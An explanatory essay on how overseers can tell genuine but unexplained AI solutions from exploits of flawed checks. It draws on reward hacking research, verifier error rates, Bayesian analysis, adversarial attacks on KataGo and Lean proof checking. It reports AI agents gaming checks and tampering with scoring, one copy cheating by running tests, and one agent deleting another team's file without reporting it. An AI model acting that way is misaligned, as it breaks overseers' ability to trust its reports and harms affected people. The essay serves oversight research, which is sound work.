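# Telling superhuman solutions from exploits when overseers cannot check them

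## When a system succeeds in a way nobody can explain

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Nobody has to show the system how to do the task, so it can find solutions that experts in the field do not recognise and cannot explain. Some of these solutions are discoveries, while others score well only because the scoring was flawed. Telling them apart when nobody can judge the solutions directly is an open problem in AI safety, and it grows as people give AI systems work they could not do themselves.

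*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI laboratory DeepMind, compares two unexpected solutions. The Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with its 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal. A simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one flipped the red block over instead, because its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face. The post places both on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, from undesirable to desirable, according to how well the designers specified the task. It says of these solutions that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

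Go was the easy case because its rules define winning exactly and AlphaGo's training rewarded winning. Commentators first took Move 37 for a mistake. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that about a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it. But nobody had to understand the move to know that AlphaGo had won.

Exact rules settle who won a game, but a win may not show that the winner plays well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. One of them beat a version of KataGo that played without its usual look-ahead search, by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The same strategy loses to human amateurs, so its wins over KataGo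 don't demonstrate skill at Go.

The Lego task had no rulebook, and it is easy to leave out a condition when specifying what counts as success. The example comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017), in which the arm earned part of its reward for grasping the brick. Popov and colleagues counted the brick as grasped if it was at least three centimetres above the table, reasoning that only a brick in the gripper could be that high. In one version of the reward, they measured height from the wrong point on the brick, so the arm could earn the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

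The hard case combines an unexplained solution with a reward that may be wrong. Each earlier example had only one of these problems. Experts could not explain Move 37 when they saw it, but the rules of the game settled who had won. The Lego reward was wrong, but anyone who watched the arm could see that it had stacked nothing. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe two possible explanations for the hard case. The strategy may be a good one that people had never discovered, or it may be a bad one that scores well because it has taken the system into situations the designers did not have in mind, where the reward is wrong. In both cases the overseer sees a high score and a strategy that experts cannot make sense of. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can always notice when they are in this position, or tell which explanation is true.

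### Terms

The *overseer* is the person, group or system that decides whether to accept or reward an AI's solution. Farquhar and colleagues use the word for "whatever the source of the reward is", so an automatic scoring program counts. A *check* is any procedure that gives a solution a verdict or a score, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a human rating or a laboratory experiment. The *ground truth* is the fact that the check should track, such as whether the theorem holds, the patient recovers or the red block sits on the blue one. A *proxy score* is a measurement that stands in for the ground truth, as the height of a block's bottom face stood in for a grasp.

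A *genuine solution* achieves what the overseer wanted, whether or not anyone understands how. An *exploit* passes the check because of a flaw in it, without achieving what the overseer wanted. An exploit requires no intent to deceive; the robot arm had none. An *alien solution* works, or seems to, in a way that the relevant experts cannot explain, and it may be genuine or an exploit.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers would not want if they understood it. The phrase "if they understood it", which follows the definition in Farquhar and colleagues, extends the term to behaviour that nobody has yet recognised as bad. Krakovna and colleagues use the term *specification gaming* in much the same way, for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but not its purpose.

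### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

A check that returns a plain yes or no has four possible outcomes.

| | The check accepts | The check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine solution** | The overseer gets what they wanted | False negative: a working solution goes to waste |
| **Exploit** | False positive: a failure passes for a success | The check catches a failed attempt |

Strictly speaking, the exploit in the bottom right corner was only attempted, because the check did not have the flaw that the exploit targeted.

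False negatives are common even in mathematics, where answers look easy to grade. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checks used in training, reports an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based graders had rejected. About 38.5% of them were correct, and most of those had been rejected because of language, formatting or notation. For example, a grader that compares text may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2".

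A language model grading without an answer key makes errors for a different reason, which bears more directly on alien solutions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems with known solutions. The judges recognised correct answers far more reliably on easy problems than on hard ones. They tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were judging, and on hard problems their own answer was often wrong. Such a judge is most likely to reject a genuine solution when it can't solve the problem itself.

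False positives are exploits that pass the check. The same survey describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses test suites to judge AI systems' repairs to real software. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker given repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that weak tests of this sort accept the same wrong program every time. The error therefore does not average out over many attempts, and the same failure keeps being rewarded.

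A little arithmetic shows why this matters more than the raw error rate. Let *a* be the probability that a check accepts a wrong answer and *b* the probability that it rejects a right one. If errors strike at random, a right answer earns a reward of 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The difference is

J = 1 − *a* − *b*,

and as long as J is above zero, training still pushes towards right answers, only more slowly. With 40% of verdicts inverted, right answers earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with that much noise in which a model still climbed from about 5% to 72% on a standard set of mathematics problems, against 76% with clean rewards. Other models proved more fragile, and one collapsed at 30%.

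A system can learn to exploit systematic errors in its checker, but not random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and ended up performing about as well as they did with a clean checker. Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. In one run, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word, still did mostly sound arithmetic, and stalled at 64% correct, compared with 86% under a clean checker. In another run, the checker accepted any response that contained "python". The model began writing imitation program code with an arbitrary number as its output, and its success rate fell to 0.6%. The share of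 wrong answers that the checker accepted at the start did not predict these outcomes, and performance could collapse even when that share was very low.

These are small models and a toy task. The evidence from flaws that nobody planted is more mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which leaky programming tests inflated the training reward by about eight points, while accuracy on fresh problems hardly changed. They conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether the system can find the flaw and reproduce what triggers it.

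Outside training, the consequences of a wrong judgment are different. An overseer who rejects a genuine solution loses a discovery and probably never learns of the loss. An overseer who accepts an exploit may build on it, and the harm depends on the use. A flipped Lego block harms nobody, but a drug that only appeared to work could harm people.

### The limits of patching

When developers notice reward hacking, they usually change the reward so that the bad behaviour is no longer rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues call this patching, and Popov and colleagues did it with their robot arm. Besides flipping the brick, the arm grasped it in ways that made stacking impossible, and held on to it because letting go would end one reward before the next began. The arm they eventually trained stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

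All of those failures were easy to see on video. Krakovna and colleagues describe a different case, in which a simulated hand was learning to grasp an object from a human evaluator's ratings. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The evaluator was therefore rewarding the exploit, and more ratings from the same viewpoint would only have strengthened it. Fixing the problem required someone who knew the hand's actual position.

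*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) states this point as a theorem. Let *p* be the share of a system's answers that the check accepts, and *q* the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. The share of answers that are right is then *p*(1 − *q*). Training pushes *p* up regardless of *q*. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the score improves, but the share of right answers falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

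Moya and colleagues argue that an overseer cannot detect exploits from the training record alone. They imagine two worlds with the same check. In one, every answer the check accepts is right, and in the other, some are wrong. The check gives the same verdicts in both, and training responds only to verdicts, so the complete record, down to the system's internal parameters, follows the same statistical pattern in both. An alarm that uses only the record must therefore go off as often in the world without exploits as in the world with them. By a similar argument, no method that uses only this record can guarantee to make exploits rarer without also making right answers rarer, because the right and wrong answers among those accepted could be swapped without changing the record. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the check, such as an audit that establishes whether particular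 accepted answers are right.

The proof assumes that the check never rejects a right answer, and it rules out guarantees that hold whatever the truth is. Patching has worked as well as it has because a person who reads the answers and knows the subject brings the kind of outside information required, so its success is limited by what that person knows.

More capable systems strain this arrangement. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate flaw in a specification that a poorer one would never reach, so a reward that was good enough for last year's system may fail with this year's. Mistakes also become harder to see. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the same judge caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Weak models contradicted themselves, while strong models made an early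 slip, such as missing a case, and then reasoned from it consistently, so the result read like a good solution. The models in that study are now old, and both the judges and the models they assess have improved since. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports mixed results on whether more capable systems hack their rewards more often, but finds that the hacking has become more sophisticated.

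*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in which copies of its Claude model outperformed human researchers, and some of them also gamed the set-up. Nine copies looked for better ways to train a strong AI model using only a much weaker one as teacher. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and the Claude copies reached 0.97 after five further days. The copies' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems that they had not seen, but it brought no significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a full-scale model. On a task that involved predicting whether code was correct, one copy cheated by running the code against tests and reading off the answer. The researchers were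 able to catch and disqualify such entries because they could still follow what the copies had done and why. Anthropic warns that this may not last, and that the result could be an "alien science" whose findings people cannot verify.

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight, and take AlphaGo as evidence that training does not keep a system inside it. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to widen the spotlight by letting overseers judge work they could not judge unaided. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that these methods will widen it far enough, and propose using a training method called MONA to keep the system inside it.

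### Correct, wanted, understood

Discussions of alien solutions often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the result is correct, whether it is what the overseer asked for, and whether anyone understands it.

A correct result may not be what the overseer asked for. One of Anthropic's automated researchers found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model always to choose it. Anthropic had asked for a way of learning from a weak teacher, but this method did not use the teacher at all. A grader that checked only the answers would have missed this, because most of them were correct.

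Whether people understand a solution is separate from whether it works. The flipped Lego block was easy to understand but still a failure, and Move 37 was a good move before anyone could say why. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a starker example. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is almost unreadable to people but has the "full confidence" of the organisation behind the proof-checking language Lean. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight and be something they can share and follow, so an unreadable one does not deserve the name. Their argument is about what mathematicians should want from a proof. It does not affect whether the hypothesis is true, and a machine check is evidence about that even if nobody can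 follow the steps.

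## Whether a strange solution is more likely to be an exploit

An overseer who cannot follow a solution may take its strangeness as a warning. Whether that is reasonable depends on how common exploits already are among the solutions that pass the check, and on how much more often exploits look strange than genuine solutions do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two:

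odds that a strange solution is an exploit = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the number of exploits per genuine solution among everything that passes the check. The likelihood ratio is the share of exploits that look strange divided by the share of genuine solutions that look strange.

### A worked example

Suppose 50 solutions pass a check, of which 20 are genuine and 30 are exploits. Before looking at any of them, the overseer should give each a 60% chance of being an exploit. If 10 of the genuine solutions and 27 of the exploits look strange, then 27 of the 37 strange solutions, or 73%, are exploits. In the formula, the prior odds are 30 to 20, or 1.5, and the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 50%, or 1.8, so the odds become 2.7 to 1. Strangeness raises the probability by only 13 percentage points because half of the genuine solutions look strange too.

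If people have already tried every familiar method on the problem and failed, any genuine solution is almost bound to be unfamiliar. If 19 of the 20 genuine solutions look strange, the chance that a strange one is an exploit is 27 in 46, or 59%. The overseer started with 60%, so strangeness is almost no evidence either way. A familiar-looking solution is now more suspicious than a strange one, since three exploits look familiar and only one genuine solution does. For the same reason, mathematicians are wary of a short proof by standard methods when those methods have failed on the problem for a century.

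A better check has a much larger effect than either of these changes. If it lets through only 0.3 exploits for every 20 genuine solutions, and strangeness is as common in each group as it was at the start, the chance that a strange solution is an exploit drops from 73% to about 3%.

| | Chance of an exploit before looking | If it looks strange | If it looks familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak check | 60% | 73% | 23% |
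| Weak check, and familiar methods have failed | 60% | 59% | 75% |
| Strong check | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

### How much the prior varies

Real systems differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that each model attempts every scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent, assigned to free space in storage that several teams shared, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

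| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is a rough estimate. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table may be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

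These are shares of all runs, but the prior odds cover only solutions that pass the check. The two match if every cheating run passes and every honest run produces a genuine solution. If we assume this and use the example's likelihood ratio of 1.8, a strange solution has about a 1.4% chance of being an exploit if it comes from GPT-6.2 Astra, and about a 75% chance if it comes from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

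But honest runs often fail, especially on harder problems. Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra still cheats in 0.8% of runs but works on a problem so hard that only one honest run in 100 succeeds. About 45% of the solutions that pass would then be exploits. A harder problem doesn't necessarily make the flaws in a check harder to find. If the system can't solve a problem at all, every solution that passes is an exploit. This especially affects overseers, who most want help with problems near or beyond the limit of what anyone can do.

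The share of successes that involved cheating is a closer measure of the prior odds. The *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, puts this share at 16% for hard tasks. The report covers agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026.

The same model can also cheat at very different rates in different circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which shared a record of their work. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held any examples. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agreement among many agents is therefore weaker evidence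 that a strange solution is sound if they could see one another's work, because they may all have copied a single exploit.

Measured cheating rates leave out cheating that nobody noticed. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to flag cheating in agents' reasoning and actions. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. A monitor is most likely to miss exploits that neither it nor its designers would recognise, and those exploits matter most here. A measured cheating rate is therefore a reasonable prior for ordinary exploits but probably too low for alien ones.

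### The optimizer's curse

So far the example has used a fixed collection of passing solutions, but AI systems usually find solutions by trying many candidates and keeping the one that scores best. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because of a large scoring error in its favour, so picking the highest score selects for errors as well as quality.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased. In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall grows as the search covers more of these worthless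 options, averaging about 2.0 with 30 options and about 3.2 with 1,000.

The effect is smaller when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) puts the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a programming error.

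Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The simplest version fits in one line. Let *X* be the true quality of a solution, measured so that quality across all candidates follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Let *V* be the check's error, which is independent of quality and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The overseer sees only the score *s*, which is the sum of the two. The average true quality of solutions with that score is

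E[*X* | *X* + *V* = *s*] = *s* / (1 + σ²).

The variance of the scores is 1 + σ², and true quality contributes 1 of it. On average, a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of a score reflects quality and the rest is error. If quality and error vary equally, so that σ² is 1, a solution that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2.

The formula also shows when an overseer should trust a strange solution less than a familiar one. Suppose a familiar solution scores 2 and a strange one scores 3. If the check is accurate on the familiar kind (σ² = 0.25) and unreliable on the strange kind (σ² = 4), their expected qualities are 1.6 and 0.6, so the overseer should choose the familiar solution despite its lower score. If the check were equally accurate on both, the strange solution would have an expected quality of 2.4 and would be the better choice. The strange solution is discounted more only because the check is less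 accurate on it, not because people can't follow it.

### When a few errors are enormous

If scoring errors are normally distributed, the scores of selected solutions tend to be too high, but a higher score still means a better solution on average. That may not hold if the check is usually accurate but occasionally fails badly, as when a bug in the scoring program lets a candidate solution set its own score.

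For example, suppose σ² is 1 for 99% of candidates, but the check malfunctions on the other 1% and its errors there have a standard deviation of 10.

| Score | Average quality, ordinary errors only | Average quality, with malfunctions | Chance that the check malfunctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 7% |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.34 | 91% |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.08 | over 99.9% |

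The malfunctions hardly matter for scores up to about 4. A solution that scores 6 is worth less on average than one that scores 2, because true quality that high is so rare that a malfunction is the more likely explanation.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind for heavy-tailed errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The mixture in the table is not heavy-tailed in this strict sense, but it behaves similarly over the range shown. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to something very large, usually one is extreme and the other is ordinary. If errors are heavy-tailed and true quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the score threshold for selecting solutions eventually brings their average quality back towards the average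 for all candidates, so selecting for extreme scores ends up no better than picking at random. If very large errors become rare fast enough and there is no upper limit on quality, the average quality of the selected solutions grows without bound as the threshold rises.

The proof for both cases assumes that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. If low-quality solutions tend to have larger errors, for instance, selection could do more harm than the theorem implies.

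Whether real checks have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are AI models that score text in place of human raters. They scored tens of thousands of samples, some assembled from random text fragments and others written by a chat model. The scores mostly followed a nearly normal curve, and a directed search for text with extreme scores found only modest ones. This is encouraging for those two models, but both were small, and the experiment measured scores rather than errors. A test suite that fails to check some cases may also behave quite differently from a reward model.

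Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the score prevents the extreme outcome, because no error can then be unboundedly large. Many checks already have capped scores, such as a test suite that a program either passes or fails. But a cap does not remove exploits. An exploit that passes gets full marks, just as a genuine solution does, so the overseer still has to ask how many exploits pass for each genuine solution.

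### Strange play against KataGo

Researchers have studied strange solutions that beat a superhuman Go program and established that they were exploits. The program, KataGo, learned mainly by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to evaluate each position and a search to look ahead through possible continuations. The length of the search is measured in visits per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

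The attack that got KataGo to pass too early worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. Wang and colleagues then blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing was safe, and trained a new attacker against the modified program. The new attacker found what they call a cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo misjudges how vulnerable the ring is, while human players handle such positions easily. The attacker won 95.7% of games against the modified KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% against the unmodified program at 10 million visits. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

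Like the first attacker, this one loses to amateurs, so it cannot be winning through general strength. Its moves looked bizarre from the start, but only those losses showed that they were an exploit.

KataGo's developer responded by adding hand-made cyclic positions to the program's training games. The next networks defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against these networks and also tried two defences of their own. The first was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to resist. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes images differently, in case the original design caused the weakness. The new network reached professional level but still lost to cyclic attacks.

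| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 network, trained on cyclic positions | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network, trained on cyclic positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 network, trained on more positions | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
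| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

KataGo searched 16 times as much in the later test, and more search generally makes it harder to beat, so the drop from 65% to 56% doesn't show progress between 2023 and 2024. The defences somewhat increased the computing power needed for an attack, but training an attacker still took relatively little. The newly trained attacker in the last row used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network it beat.

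In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying problem, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions in which its way of judging a group fails.

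### Strange to people, or new to the check

The KataGo results help separate two properties that are easy to confuse. A solution is strange to people if experts do not recognise it or cannot explain it. It is far from the validated cases if it differs, in ways that affect the check, from the solutions on which people have tested the check against the ground truth. The two properties often occur together, because people usually validate a check on solutions they understand.

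A solution's strangeness does not always indicate whether it is an exploit. Move 37 seemed strange to people, but the rules of Go were as reliable a check on that game as on any other. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, starting an answer with the ordinary word "Certainly" was enough to fool the checker. An overseer who investigated only strange-looking answers would not have examined those.

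A solution's distance from the validated cases is evidence that it may be an exploit, but its oddness to a person is not, because a check's mistakes depend on how it works and what its designers allowed for. Splitting up the opening example shows how strangeness could still appear to matter. Multiplying the example's numbers by five gives 100 genuine solutions and 150 exploits that pass. Suppose that they divide as follows.

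| | Genuine | Exploits | Share that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the validated cases, strange | 12 | 2 | 14% |
| Near the validated cases, familiar | 48 | 8 | 14% |
| Far from the validated cases, strange | 38 | 133 | 78% |
| Far from the validated cases, familiar | 2 | 7 | 78% |

In total, 135 of the 185 strange solutions are exploits, the same 73% as before. But once the overseer knows whether a solution is close to or far from the cases on which people have validated the check, its strangeness doesn't change the probability that it is an exploit. Strange solutions are exploits more often overall only because most of them are far from those cases.

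Experts who read solutions can also catch exploits, but only in solutions they can follow. If they caught 12 of the 15 familiar exploits in the table, only 3 of the remaining 53 familiar solutions would be exploits, or about 6%, while the figure for strange solutions would stay at 73%. Strangeness matters in this case because it prevents experts from checking the solution. Overseers need another way to check strange solutions, because rejecting them all would throw away the 50 genuine ones among the 185.

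A solution's distance from the validated cases is the better guide in principle, but it is hard to measure, and people can misjudge it. The attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained mostly used the same basic trick, varying the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. To human players these differences were subtle and made the attack no harder to defend against, but KataGo could learn to beat one version and then lose to the next. A new solution may likewise look to an expert like a small variation on validated cases and still fall outside what the check can handle.

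Developers already use a rough measure of distance when they train language models with reward models. They penalise the model for moving too far from its starting version, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. This is meant to keep the model's answers close to those on which the reward model was trained, where the reward model's errors should be small. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and others in which a model's true performance began to fall once this divergence grew too large, which supports the view that distance matters.

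A penalty on average distance can miss rare exploits. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while its divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. It can do this by behaving normally nearly all the time and very rarely exploiting an enormous error. An exploit worth a million points, used once in 10,000 answers, raises the model's average by 100 points, while the other 9,999 answers look the same as before. Kwa and colleagues don't show that training would find such behaviour, and they think other outcomes are more likely under the usual penalty. Still, an overseer judging a particular solution needs to know how far that solution is from the validated cases, which an average over the system's answers doesn't show. Some researchers instead look inside the system for signs that it produced an answer for unusual reasons.

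An overseer can also try the strange method on problems with known answers. If it does well there, the check has been tested on solutions of the same unfamiliar kind, so the overseer has more reason to trust its result on the new problem. How much more depends on how closely the known problems resemble the new one. For example, the best method from Anthropic's automated researchers carried over to new problems but not noticeably to a full-scale model.

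## Accepting a proof that no one has understood

In mathematics, an overseer can sometimes accept an alien solution without following it. If someone writes out a proof in a strict enough form, a computer can check every step in the same way, whether or not the method looks familiar. In November 2026, mathematicians used such a check to certify an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release, before anyone had understood it.

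### How a computer checks a proof

Proofs in mathematics journals leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic. People could in theory check one by hand, but Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that there are generally so many steps that the checking is left to a computer.

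To prove a statement formally, the author first writes it in a formal language, whose grammar allows only one reading. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of a proof that David Hilbert proposed about a century ago. A proof is a chain of statements, each of which is either an axiom, which the system accepts without proof, or follows from two earlier statements. For example, *B* follows from *A* and "if *A*, then *B*".

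Here is a toy proof, with lines 1, 2 and 4 as its axioms:

1. 12 is divisible by 4.
2. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even.
3. 12 is even. (From 1 and 2.)
4. If 12 is even, then 12² is even.
5. 12² is even. (From 3 and 4.)

To check line 3, a program only has to confirm that line 2 consists of "if", line 1, "then" and line 3. The check doesn't depend on what "even" means, so the result would be the same if a made-up word replaced "even" throughout. A longer or stranger proof contains more steps of this kind, so it takes longer to check but doesn't require more insight.

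Software for writing and checking such proofs is called a proof assistant. The one most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its users have built a shared library called Mathlib, which by Hales's count contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code. Anyone proving a new theorem can use these instead of starting from the axioms.

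A complete Lean theorem can fit on two lines. This one comes from LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 :=
  rfl
```

The first line names and states the theorem, and the second is the proof. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. Lean passes the statement and the proof to its *kernel*, the small program that checks every step. The kernel evaluates both sides of the equation, gets 2 for each, and accepts the proof. If the statement were 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel would reject the proof. An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then accepts the file with a warning, and a later check can find every theorem that depends on the missing proof.

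Lean's logic differs from Hilbert's in its details. It is a type theory, in which every expression has a type. For example, the number 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. To check a proof, the kernel uses fixed rules to work out the expression's type and checks that it matches the statement.

A person, a search program or an AI system finds the proof, and the kernel only checks it. As *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains, the search can take a terrible route or contain bugs without harm, because only the kernel can admit a theorem. This separation matters more now that AI writes formal proofs much faster than people can read them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's models produced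 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem.

### The trusted base

The *trusted base* consists of the parts of the checking procedure that must be correct for a kernel's verdict to be reliable. The proof, however long, is not part of it, because the kernel would catch a mistake in the proof.

| Part of the trusted base | What has to be right | How people reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
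| The formal statement | It means what the overseer thinks it means | Experts read it and the definitions it uses |
| The logic | Its rules never lead to a false theorem | Logicians compare it with standard set theory |
| The kernel | The program applies the rules correctly | Several people write kernels independently |
| The compiler, operating system and hardware | They run the kernel as written | People repeat the check with other languages and machines |
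| The surrounding tools | They pass the right statement and proof to the kernel, and keep hostile code away from it | People use a sandbox and more than one comparison tool |

The logic is the part that outsiders can examine most thoroughly. Mathematicians usually take the axioms called ZFC as their foundation. Lean's type theory is consistent exactly when ZFC is consistent with the added assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large infinite sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in this extended set theory. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean that a version of set theory logicians have studied for decades is also contradictory.

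The kernel is a more practical worry, because it is a program and can have bugs. AI systems became very good at finding bugs in 2026. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more kernels and by producing one that has been proved consistent. De Moura describes this kernel, con-leche, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude wrote it and its proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from sets. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but still assumes that the set theory is consistent and that the compiler works. A second version, con-ron, is written in a different language, Rust, so a compiler bug would be unlikely to affect both.

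The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, which makes the reasoning slightly circular. But a bug in the official kernel would undermine con-leche only if the consistency proof happened to depend on that bug, and other kernels can recheck the proof.

The surrounding tools are in the trusted base because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is processing it. Authors use these to automate tedious steps, but a hostile author could use them to tamper with the computer or change how the statement reads. The precautions an overseer needs therefore depend on who wrote the proof, even though the kernel's verdict does not. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. For everyday work with honest authors, the double check mark that Lean displays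 next to a theorem is enough. Lean's developers put AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category and recommend the strictest checks for them. This is a judgment about risk, since training a system on the kernel's verdicts rewards it for finding flaws in the kernel, even if nobody intended that.

### Four questions about AI-written proofs

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models, about 45% of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, responded with the blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which lists four questions to ask before believing a theorem because of AI-written Lean code. When he wrote it, nobody had systematically answered these questions for many of OpenAI's results, though he had no reason to expect that any of the results would fail.

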